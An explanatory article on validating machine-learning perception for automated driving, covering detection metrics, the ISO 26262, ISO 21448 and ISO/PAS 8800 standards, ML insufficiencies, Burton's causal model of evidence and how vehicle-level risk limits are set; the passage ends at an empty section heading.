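# Safety validation of machine-learning perception in highly automated driving

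## What a driving perception stack does and which safety standards apply to it

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without continuous control by a human driver. It needs a current description of where the lanes run, which objects are nearby and how they are moving. Engineers call the sensors, trained models and fusion software that produce this description the perception stack. Its central components are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Safety validation means showing, with evidence that an assessor can check, that the finished system poses no unreasonable risk in traffic. Neural networks make this difficult because they produce errors even when every component functions as built, and because the errors that matter most are too rare to count at a reasonable cost.

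### From sensor data to a braking decision

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h, which is 10 metres per second. Under firm braking (5 metres per second squared), the car needs 10 metres to stop. That leaves 20 metres, or about two seconds, to detect her and begin braking. A stack that processes ten frames per second can use roughly twenty frames in that time, or fewer once processing delay is counted.

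Cameras, lidar and radar detect a pedestrian in different ways. A camera records a detailed grid of brightness and colour values but does not measure distance directly. A lidar emits laser pulses and computes distance from the time each pulse takes to return, producing a cloud of points in space. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the points at 30 metres are about 10 centimetres apart, so a person half a metre wide returns about five of them in each row. A radar emits radio waves and measures distance and, through the Doppler shift, the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. It works in fog and darkness, but it resolves direction coarsely, and a human body reflects much less of the signal than a car does.

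The detector takes in these data and outputs a list of objects. For camera images it is usually a convolutional neural network, a model that passes small filters over the image in many layers. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of weights until the network's outputs closely match labels that people have drawn on example images. The weights are normally fixed once the network is in the vehicle. The network proposes rectangles, called bounding boxes, for each frame, and gives each box a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes below a chosen score and merges those that overlap heavily. With a threshold of 0.5, the list includes the pedestrian if her box scores 0.8 but omits her if it scores 0.3.

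*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) divides perception into low-level perception, which extracts edges, textures and basic shapes, and high-level perception, which combines them to recognise objects and interpret the scene. The boundary is loose in practice because a single convolutional network does much of both, with early layers that respond to edges and later layers that respond to combinations of edges.

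Fusion then combines the sensor data. The software projects the lidar points into the camera image and takes the pedestrian's distance from the points that fall inside her box. A radar return at the same place adds her speed towards or away from the car. Some developers write the fusion rules by hand, and others train a network for this step too. A tracker links the detections over time. It predicts where she should be in the next frame, compares the prediction with the new detections and corrects its estimate of her position and velocity. Trackers typically wait for a few matching detections before they confirm an object, and they keep a confirmed object for a short while when detections are missing. One missed frame in the middle of a track therefore does little harm, but a run of misses at the start can delay confirmation long enough to use up the two seconds.

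The planner receives a list of confirmed objects with their classes, positions and velocities, predicts how they will move, and chooses a path and speed. In designs that keep these stages separate, this list is the planner's only information about the scene. If perception misses a pedestrian, even a planner that works correctly will continue along a path that appears clear. The trained model comes early in the process, between the raw data and the object list, and the conventional software after it can correct only some of its errors.

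### Counting detections and misses

Testers evaluate a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. A true positive is a detection that matches a real object. A false positive is a detection with no matching object, and a false negative is a real object with no matching detection. Testers do not count true negatives, because an image contains an unlimited number of places that correctly have no box.

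Two boxes match if their intersection-over-union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is high enough. Suppose the annotator's box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This is a true positive under the common rule that a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5, but if the minimum is 0.7, the same output counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the minimum IoU used.

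Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If a test set contains 200 pedestrian labels and the detector matches 190 of them, recall is 0.95 and the miss rate is 0.05. The ten misses could be ten people missed for one frame each, which a tracker would bridge, or one person missed in ten successive frames, and recall is the same in both cases. For safety, the more informative unit is often the encounter, which is the whole time that one road user is relevant to the vehicle.

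A lower confidence threshold raises recall but also lets through more false positives, so no setting removes the hazards of both missed objects and false positives. The standard ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

### Operating conditions and levels of automation

How much a missed pedestrian matters also depends on where the vehicle drives and who is watching the road. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer specifies that the system can function. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines these conditions broadly enough to include places, times and weather, as well as conditions of the vehicle itself, such as its speed and the capability of its sensors. For example, an ODD might be divided motorways in daylight, without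 snow, at up to 95 km/h.

SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, created a scale from 0 to 5 that describes how driving is divided between human and machine. Levels 2 and above differ as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
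| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Fallback means taking over the driving, or bringing the vehicle into a state of reduced risk, after a failure or at the edge of the ODD. At level 2, the driver is responsible for noticing a pedestrian the system has missed. At level 3, the driver may be doing something else and needs time to take over, so they cannot step in within two seconds. At levels 4 and 5, the system alone must carry out the fallback safely. Safety therefore depends more on perception from level 3 upwards, even when the same network is also used in level 2 cars.

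### ISO 26262 and the control of faults

ISO 26262, the oldest of the relevant standards, covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction can come from a random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, or from a systematic fault, such as a programming error.

Engineers first list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle and grade each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain). Exposure, the probability of the driving situation, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Together, the three grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Events below A are labelled QM,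 for ordinary quality management. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, when all three class numbers are at least 1, a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

For example, a failure to brake for a pedestrian in city traffic is rated S3, E4 and C3, which sums to 10 and gives integrity level D. If an attentive driver could easily step in, the controllability rating falls to C1, the sum to 8 and the level to B. Removing the driver therefore raises the function's integrity level, even if its software has not changed.

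The safety requirements that engineers derive from the hazard inherit its level, down to individual pieces of software. The level determines which development methods the standard recommends, and how strongly. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 such methods in Part 6, the part on software, including coding guidelines, design reviews, error detection and measures of how much of the code the tests have exercised. The paper summarises the reasoning behind them as the principle that sufficiently rigorous development makes the remaining risk from software failure acceptable. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but no failure rate for software, and a developer who has applied the methods for ASIL D has not thereby measured how often the program fails.

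This approach suits conventional code. A brake controller has a specification, and an engineer can check each refinement of the design against the one before it. The approach fails at the first step for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a training set cannot replace the missing specification, since it is a finite collection of cases with no guarantee that it represents the rest. An engineer also cannot read the logic of a neural network from its weights.

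They estimated how much of the standard's verification and testing remains usable under each of these two obstacles by judging whether each method still applies and weighting it by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification but with an interpretable model, about half remains usable in both categories (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing). With a specification but an uninterpretable model, almost all of the testing remains usable (0.97), but only about a quarter of the verification does (0.26). The scores rest on the two researchers' own judgement of which methods apply and don't measure how many accidents the lost methods would have prevented. A deep pedestrian detector has both problems at once, a combination they did not score. ISO now has a draft of a new Part 6 out for enquiry among its members, which will replace the 2018 edition.

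A more basic limit is that the older series covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and a perception system can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. If the pedestrian carries a large umbrella at dusk and the training data contained few such people, the network might give her box a score of 0.3, in which case the software discards it and the car does not brake. This can happen even when the camera delivers a correct image, the processor carries out every multiplication correctly, and the code implements the network as designed. Engineers looking for a fault would find none. ISO writes in the introduction to the later ISO 21448 that the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

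### ISO 21448 and the hazards of a system without faults

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), widely known as SOTIF, covers this gap. It addresses hazards caused by two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers asked for, such as a rule for following distance that leaves too little room. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range or a detector's low accuracy at dusk. Either is harmless until a triggering condition, here the umbrella in poor light, makes it cause an error. The standard applies to driver assistance from level 1 up to full automation and includes foreseeable misuse. It does not cover faults, which fall under ISO 26262, or cyberattacks.

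The central idea of the standard is a division of driving scenarios along two lines: whether the developers know the scenario, and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the resulting areas in the standard's numbering:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
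| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Until someone thinks of pedestrians with umbrellas at dusk, that scenario lies in area 3, and developers can do nothing specific about it. A test drive, a simulation or a systematic analysis may reveal it, which moves it to area 2. The developers can then add suitable training data, improve the sensors, restrict the ODD to daylight or arrange for a human to take over, though a human takeover is of little use at level 4. Once tests show that the change works, the scenario moves to area 1.

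Developers can handle the known areas with ordinary engineering, by listing the scenarios and testing them one by one. Area 3 is harder because its scenarios are unknown by definition, so developers have to infer its size. The standard still requires them to evaluate the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios against an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk that counts as tolerable. It provides a framework for that judgement but no figure. Much of the statistical difficulty of validating perception comes from the requirement to evaluate this residual risk.

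A component with a low integrity level under ISO 26262 still needs analysis under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give the example of a level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Perception software checks whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies the lane markings and road geometry as good enough, the function becomes available and drivers let go when they should be steering. The fault-based analysis rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard of severity S2 and controllability C2, which calls for an assessment of the residual risk. They assumed for the example that this risk was too high, so the case demonstrates a gap in procedure but doesn't show how large the danger is. A team that uses the QM label to decide which networks to scrutinize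 will overlook some that can contribute to injuries.

ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies of machine-learning algorithms. In 2018, however, Salay and Czarnecki wrote that the draft standard dealt with hazards and vehicle tests and had no counterpart to the software requirements of ISO 26262. A developer could learn from the draft that a detector's weakness at dusk was a safety matter, but would find much less on how to specify, train and check the detector.

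### ISO/PAS 8800 and the development of the trained model

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 to supply that guidance. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before reaching the wider agreement needed for a full International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It also applies beyond perception. For example, it covers an engine controller that uses a trained model to improve performance, but ISO 21448 does not.

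Different safety standards apply to different parts of the perception stack. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that an AI system contains one or more AI components, each of which may be an AI model, such as a neural network with its weights, or a piece of pre- or post-processing. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the system as a whole and the model. A conventional routine that rescales the camera image before it enters the network remains under ISO 26262, even though it belongs to the AI system. Their case study concerns a battery's state of charge, which needs no complex sensors, but for a camera-based detector, ISO 21448 applies as well.

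The work begins with safety requirements, which the developers of the whole vehicle function give to the AI system's developers. The requirements for the pedestrian detector must define the range of inputs for which they hold and limit the output errors that could cause harm, so "detect pedestrians" is not precise enough. The document does not cover hazard analysis, so someone must already have worked out which errors are dangerous for the vehicle.

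Data have their own lifecycle, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, along with a safety analysis of the dataset. This differs considerably from conventional software practice. If the detector misses people with umbrellas because the dataset contains too few of them, the defect arose in the dataset, and reviewing the code would not reveal it. Other clauses cover the choice of model and architecture, testing of the model alone and within the larger system, and how far developers may trust their training tools.

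Development under this scheme is iterative. If the detector cannot meet its requirements, or the team cannot produce convincing evidence that it does, the problem goes back to the designers of the vehicle function. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the designers can then narrow the operating conditions, add a second kind of sensor or algorithm, or introduce redundancy. After release, the team collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the safety argument and, where necessary, retrains the detector, which must then be validated and approved again.

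The document mainly gives principles for building each project's assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI elements are safe enough. It does not specify how good a detector must be. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would by themselves achieve an acceptably low risk. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the document and set different requirements for detecting the same pedestrian, and an assessor would have to judge the reasoning in each case.

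ISO lists the 2024 edition at stage 90.92, which means it remains published but is to be revised. The catalogue of Serbia's national standards body dates that status to 10 February 2026 and lists two preliminary projects, for a Part 1 and a Part 2, as abandoned. ISO 21448 is also at stage 90.92, so developers who build their processes on either document now will probably have to adapt them.

### Documents for the complete driving system

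Other publications address the automated vehicle as a whole. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report, gave guidance on the safety of automated driving systems. Its successor, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, appeared on 29 April 2025 and covers design, verification, validation and operation for levels 3 and 4. It adds objectives and formal requirements to the earlier guidance, and an annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO/TS 5083 has also been due for revision since December 2025, and a project for the next edition is under way.

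UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the standard prescribes no particular technology and gives guidance for a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The third edition, published in March 2023, added examples for autonomous trucks.

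## What a machine-learning insufficiency is

A machine-learning (ML) insufficiency is a limitation of a trained model that can cause wrong outputs even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. For example, a pedestrian detector might tend to miss people carrying large umbrellas at dusk. This limitation is a property of the trained weights, so the detector has it even on a sunny day with no umbrella in sight, as does every car that runs the same weights.

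*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses an older, narrower definition, under which an insufficiency must be "inherent to the technology of DNNs", or deep neural networks. The paper also divides limitations into nature, such as the lack of causal reasoning, and nurture, such as biased data or poor labels, which better training can often fix. A strict reading of the definition would exclude the umbrella problem, because a few thousand more images might solve it. The broader definition is more useful for a safety analysis, because the car can still hit the pedestrian until someone adds those images.

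### Faults, triggers, errors, failures and hazards

Replacing the processor or correcting the code removes a fault of the kind that ISO 26262 covers, but it does not remove an insufficiency, because even a perfect copy of the model contains it.

A triggering condition is part of the scene. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes it as a combination of circumstances that includes the missed object and, for example, bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

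An error is a single wrong output, such as one missing bounding box in one frame. The same error can have different sources. A detector may miss a stop sign because fog has blurred it or because someone has stuck an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network, in the scene. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that developers should look for the sources of errors, since a remedy for one source may do nothing about another.

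A failure means that the function has not delivered what safety requires of it. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the requirement as a safety contract:

for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the vehicle, M(i) is the output of the complete ML system, and G is the set of guarantees that this output must satisfy. The system fails when the assumptions hold but M(i) does not satisfy the guarantees. The guarantees can allow a limited number of consecutive misses, so many errors are not failures.

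A hazard is a potential source of harm at the level of the whole vehicle, such as a possible collision with a person ahead. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use "hazardous event" for hazardous behaviour that occurs in a situation where it can hurt someone. A car that wrongly fails to brake on an empty road has not caused a hazardous event, because nobody is in danger.

### The path from training data to a collision

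Burton, then at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, arranged these terms into a causal model adapted from a general theory of dependable computing, in which faults cause erroneous states, which in turn cause failures. In his version, limits of the training data or of the machine-learning model's architecture cause an insufficiency. The insufficiency has no effect until an input contains a triggering condition, and then the machine-learning model produces a wrong output. Post-processing, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with another sensor, may compensate for the error. If it does not, the error can lead to an unsafe action. Burton excludes faults in the computer that runs the machine-learning model, which he leaves to functional safety.

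Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h towards a bicycle courier who has stopped in the lane to turn left, with a large insulated box on his back. The developers collected their training images in towns with few couriers, so the detector learned to recognise cyclists from behind mainly by the outline of the head and shoulders. This dependence on the outline is the insufficiency, and the shortage of courier images is its cause. The box hides the outline and low sun reduces the contrast. Together, these are the triggering condition. The detector gives the courier a confidence score of 0.3, so the software discards his bounding box.

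At ten frames per second, the car advances 1.5 metres per frame. In this example, the tracker confirms an object after three matching detections, and the contract requires every cyclist in the lane to be on the object list within 1.5 seconds of coming within 60 metres. If the detector misses a cyclist in the first ten frames, the tracker confirms him after 1.2 seconds, at 42 metres. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the detector's ten errors have not caused the system to fail.

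If the detector misses the courier in the first 25 frames, the system violates the contract after 1.5 seconds. The car is then 37.5 metres away and could still stop comfortably, so the failure comes some time before a collision. The tracker confirms the courier only when the car is 19.5 metres away. On a dry road, the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and stop in about 14 metres. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it hits him at about 20 km/h.

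Post-processing could have prevented this. The lidar receives a dense cluster of points from the courier and his box, and a fusion rule that treats any such cluster in the lane as an obstacle would have made the car brake early. A rule that ignores clusters without a matching camera detection, perhaps written to stop the car from braking for steam, would pass the miss on to the planner.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the harm. The colour of the courier's box affects only the image, road friction affects only the collision, and the courier's presence in the lane affects both. Only conditions that affect the input can be triggering conditions, so an engineer looking for the cause of the misses can vary the box and the sunlight and ignore friction. The engineer does have to account for friction when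 estimating the severity of those misses.

A triggering condition usually makes a miss more likely but not certain. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, estimated such probabilities for a lidar detector. Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions influence which others, with nodes for occlusion, truncation, weather, road condition, illumination and reflection. The researchers then used about 20,000 labelled instances, recorded mostly on highways near Stuttgart, to calculate the strength of each link separately for each cell of a grid around the car. The detector missed largely occluded objects more often than fully visible ones and performed better close to the car.

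Adee and colleagues also reversed the calculation to estimate how probable each condition was, given a miss. This probability must be interpreted with care because it depends on how common the condition is. If 90% of the recordings come from daytime, about 90% of the misses will occur in daytime even if light has no effect. The network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72 to 76%, which is hard to judge without knowing how accurate always guessing the same outcome would have been. As Adee and colleagues acknowledge, the experts may have left influences out of the diagram, and rare conditions such as tunnel lighting give unstable estimates.

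### Model, specification or sensor

The courier was a clear case of an insufficient model. In harder cases, it helps to check whether the specification covers the situation and whether the sensor data contain enough information for a correct answer. If both are true and the output is still wrong, the model is insufficient.

If an annotator labels a wheelchair user in a training image as a pushchair, the wrong label is a possible cause of an insufficiency. One such label among a million images may leave the model's behaviour practically unchanged, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a little label noise in training can even help a network generalise. If many annotators make the same mistake, the network learns it and the model becomes insufficient. If they made it because the labelling instructions never mentioned wheelchairs, the specification is insufficient as well. The same mistake in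 the test set does not change the model but distorts its score, because a detector that repeats the mistake appears to be correct.

Suppose someone crosses the road in an inflatable dinosaur suit and the model doesn't recognise them as a pedestrian. The sensor is adequate, because the camera records a large, clearly visible figure. If the requirement covers every person on the road, the model is insufficient because it has failed to generalise. But Burton asks developers to define which characteristics make someone a pedestrian. If a team chose a visible head, arms and legs, its definition excludes the person in the suit, and the specification is insufficient. Such gaps are hard to avoid because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like.

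Mud on a camera lens damages no component, and wiping it off restores the image. If a thick patch hides a pedestrian completely, no model could detect her in that image. The sensor is insufficient, and so is a vehicle design that has no second view of the same area and no way to detect the blockage. If a thin film only blurs her, and a human annotator could still draw a bounding box around her, a model that misses her is insufficient because it lacks robustness, and the film is the triggering condition. If the contract assumes a clean lens, mud makes that assumption false, and the system cannot violate the contract whatever it outputs. Burton therefore calls for a separate argument that the assumptions remain true during operation.

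Electric scooters came onto the roads after developers had compiled many of their datasets. A detector trained on those data would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian, according to Abrecht and colleagues. Even if the bounding box is accurate and "pedestrian" is the closest class available, a planner that assumes walking pace will misjudge where the rider is going. The specification is insufficient because it omits scooter riders. Once the developers add them, the same detector has an ML insufficiency, even though its weights have not changed. *Risk Management Core* (2023) criticises ISO 21448 for giving guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but referring to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies.

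The distinction determines who has to act. A missing class has to be fixed through training rather than with a better camera, but more training images will not help if an opaque patch of mud blocks the camera's view.

### Published lists of safety concerns

In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and two colleagues at the automotive supplier Bosch named nine "safety concerns" about deep learning in perception. The term is broader than "insufficiency" because it covers both underlying issues that cause insufficiencies and characteristics that make a network hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, later expanded the list to fourteen. They replaced three broader concerns with six and added two new ones, then sorted all fourteen into four groups by source so that the responsible teams could deal with them.

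| Group | Unchanged since 2020 | Extended or split | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open world | Change in the world over time | Limits on specifying the ODD; incomplete coverage of the ODD | |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels | Data biases; mismatch between development data and data in service | |
| Network characteristics | Brittleness; incomprehensibility | Unreliable uncertainty estimates | Side effects of choices made in training |
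| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions in rare cases | Metrics that ignore safety | Gaps between intention, specification and implementation |

The concerns fall in different places in Burton's causal model. Biased data are a cause, and brittleness, meaning that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, is an insufficiency. Leakage instead distorts the assessment of the detector. If nearly identical frames from one drive appear in both the training and the test data, the car drives no worse, but its developers overestimate how well the detector works on new scenes. Metrics that ignore safety also distort the assessment, sometimes by making the detector look more dangerous than it is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that misses a pedestrian 500 metres away, which a standard metric counts as heavily as missing one directly in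 front of the car.

Pavlitska and colleagues use a shorter list that Sämann and colleagues drew up in 2020: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. These are properties a network lacks, whereas most items in the Bosch lists are reasons why it lacks them. Generalisation and robustness appear in some form in all three lists, as does the difficulty of understanding what a network does. Only the shortest list has efficiency as a separate item. Abrecht and colleagues treat timeliness as another property to evaluate, since a late prediction can do the same damage as a false one.

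Lack of explainability fits poorly in a list of insufficiencies, because a network that nobody can interpret may still give the right answer. Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as not directly hazardous. Burton calls it an exacerbating factor that limits both the analysis of causes and the effect of post-processing.

Neither Bosch list ranks its concerns. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the five limitations by combining the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. In the threat analysis, lack of generalisation and lack of robustness received a high risk level, explainability and plausibility a medium level, and efficiency a medium or low level depending on the scenario. These levels combine the impact of an attack with its feasibility, so they apply more to deliberate attacks, such as a misleading sticker on a vehicle,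 than to natural difficulties, such as a courier in low sun. The researchers assigned the levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts, and considered only cameras. A developer could use the ratings to decide where to look first, but they don't measure how many accidents each limitation causes.

### What AI changes for system safety

Several of the concerns would remain if engineers had programmed the perception stack by hand. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at TU Braunschweig and four companies, bases its argument on this observation. Any automated driving system, whatever technology it uses, operates in an open world where its developers cannot foresee every situation. The developers of a hand-written system would still have to define the ODD and the safe behaviour within it, and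 monitor the vehicles in service for situations they had overlooked. Similarly, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that any system that uses sensors has to build its picture of the world from limited, incomplete and noisy information.

According to Nolte and colleagues, the features that remain specific to AI are its dependence on datasets, with their labels and class distributions, and the nature of its models. A network can have so many interacting parameters that engineers cannot follow its calculations, and because it is highly nonlinear, a slight change in the input can alter the output considerably.

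In one hypothetical example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is to keep following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to slow down. The functional insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. This stems from an insufficiency of specification, because nobody specified that occluded areas may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. None of this is specific to machine learning, since a hand-written program with the same specification would drive just as fast. The remedy, however, does depend on whether the car uses machine learning. The vehicle must now allow for people in occluded areas, and if trained models handle perception and decisions, this becomes a requirement on the data, which must include labelled occluded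 areas.

Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing the vehicle's behaviour first, without regard to the technology, and only then asking which risks come from electrical faults, sensor limits or trained models. Abrecht and colleagues' grouping of concerns supports this separation. They regard the six open-world and evaluation concerns as relevant to any component of an automated driving system, and only the eight data and network concerns as specific to deep learning. These counts do not measure how much risk each group contributes.

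The two sources of risk are harder to separate for the missed courier, because the miss reflects both the variety of cyclists in the open world and their absence from the training set. A programmer writing rules for recognising cyclists might also have forgotten the box, but a reviewer could have found the rule requiring visible shoulders by reading the program. The developers of a network have to discover its dependence on visible shoulders through tests. The case for separating the two sources is stronger in the analysis of the vehicle's behaviour than in the analysis of the detector. The position paper offers its approach as a starting point and leaves how to derive a model's performance measures from vehicle-level safety measures as an open research problem.

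### Four kinds of evidence

If a failure develops along the path in Burton's model, developers can collect evidence at different points on it. Burton distinguishes four kinds.

**Residual failure rates** measure how often the complete ML system, including its post-processing, violates the contract on representative inputs. They are the most direct evidence, but a practical test covers only a small part of the possible inputs. Failures also cluster around triggering conditions, so a test set without couriers cannot be used to estimate how often the system fails on them.

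To evaluate insufficiencies, testers examine the model itself, measuring how its errors are distributed, how it responds to particular conditions and how much disturbance it tolerates. The distribution matters because a tracker can compensate for scattered missed detections but not for a long run of them, such as when the model consistently misses a cyclist carrying a box.

**The effectiveness of design-time measures** concerns the step from cause to insufficiency. In the courier case, the measure is to add training images of cyclists with boxes. The number of new images only confirms that the team applied the measure. To show that it worked, the team has to repeat the evaluation and find that the retrained detector misses fewer couriers without missing more other people.

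**The effectiveness of operation-time measures** is how well they keep a wrong output from causing a failure. Burton measures it by diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that the measures detect while the vehicle drives. In his example analysis of a pedestrian detector, plausibility checks can remove some false positives, while detecting false negatives requires a comparison with data from another sensor. The excerpt he gives lists no operation-time measure for incorrect classifications.

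A team needs to know the coverage for each weakness separately. Suppose a detector misses cyclists with boxes in 1,000 of every million encounters and cyclists in glare in 100 of every million. The lidar comparison catches 90% of the misses involving boxes, which leaves 100 failures. It catches only 20% of the glare misses, which leaves 80, perhaps because the fusion software gives less weight to the lidar in those scenes. Glare caused about 9% of the original misses but accounts for 44% of the failures. A team that knew only the overall coverage, about 84%, would have little reason to work on glare.

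Burton combines the evidence in a formula, which reads as follows in simplified notation:

if E_k ≥ VT_k and OT_k ≥ DC_k for every relevant property k, then infer that 1 − λ ≥ AC

E_k is the measured result for a property of the model, such as its recall for partly hidden cyclists, and VT_k is the validation target for that result. OT_k is the diagnostic coverage that the operation-time measures achieve, and DC_k is the required coverage. On the right, λ is the failure rate of the complete system, and AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest acceptable probability that the system fulfils its contract. Design-time measures have no separate term because E_k and λ already reflect their effect.

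The inference is inductive, so a detector could meet every target on the left and still fail too often because of a weakness that nobody included among the properties k. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and asks developers to make it as small as possible by choosing properties with a demonstrated connection to dangerous failures and by repeating the cycle of measurement and improvement. The formula specifies what a team would have to demonstrate. Burton's pedestrian example lists insufficiencies, causes, measures and metrics but contains no measured values, so it does not show whether a real detector can meet those conditions.

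## From a risk limit for the vehicle to a requirement on perception

Burton's formula compares a perception system with an acceptance criterion but doesn't specify how to set that criterion. People outside the company judge an automated vehicle by how often it hurts someone, so developers start with a limit on the risk from the whole vehicle. They then have to derive a numerical requirement for the pedestrian detector from that limit.

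### Unreasonable risk and the comparison with human drivers

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 call for the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO 26262 calls it unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", a definition that gives no numerical limit. According to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, car makers in practice examine hazards one at a time and regard the vehicle as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 does not require them to add up the risks. A vehicle with 200 hazards, each of which kills one person per 100 billion kilometres, would together kill two people per billion kilometres. UL 4600 covers this overall risk and strongly recommends summing the risks from individual hazards.

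A total makes it possible to compare the vehicle with human drivers. Under the criterion of positive risk balance, automated vehicles should cause less harm than human drivers. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry proposed this criterion in 2017 as one of several conditions, and the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise made it the main one in their public statements on safety.

The result depends heavily on which drivers serve as the baseline. Suppose human drivers cause six fatal crashes per billion kilometres, and drunk, tired or speeding drivers cause half of them while covering 5% of the distance. The other drivers then cause about 3.2 per billion kilometres. An automated vehicle that causes four is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than one who is sober, rested and within the speed limit. A robotaxi that runs only on city streets in fair weather must also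 be compared with human drivers on the same streets in the same weather.

Koopman and Widen argue that positive risk balance cannot be the only criterion, because an average hides who bears the risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed were pedestrians before, 40 of 50 would be pedestrians afterwards. A crash rate also leaves out indirect harm, such as when a car stops to avoid a crash and delays an ambulance. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, although none definitively injured anyone. Breaking the law can even improve the average. Rolling slowly through stop signs might reduce rear-end collisions, but a driving system programmed to do this at up to 5.6 mph led to a safety recall in the United States.

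A defender of the average can answer that every additional condition has a drawback. In the hypothetical case, banning the vehicle would save 20 pedestrians, but 70 other road users would die. Koopman and Widen accept that such constraints might reduce net safety. They also keep positive risk balance as one possible constraint, alongside limits on individual risks and on patterns of harm. The remaining disagreement is an ethical one about which constraint should take priority when they conflict. For perception, their argument supports a separate limit for each group of road users. Otherwise, a developer could improve the average with better vehicle detection while pedestrians became less safe.

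### What the law requires

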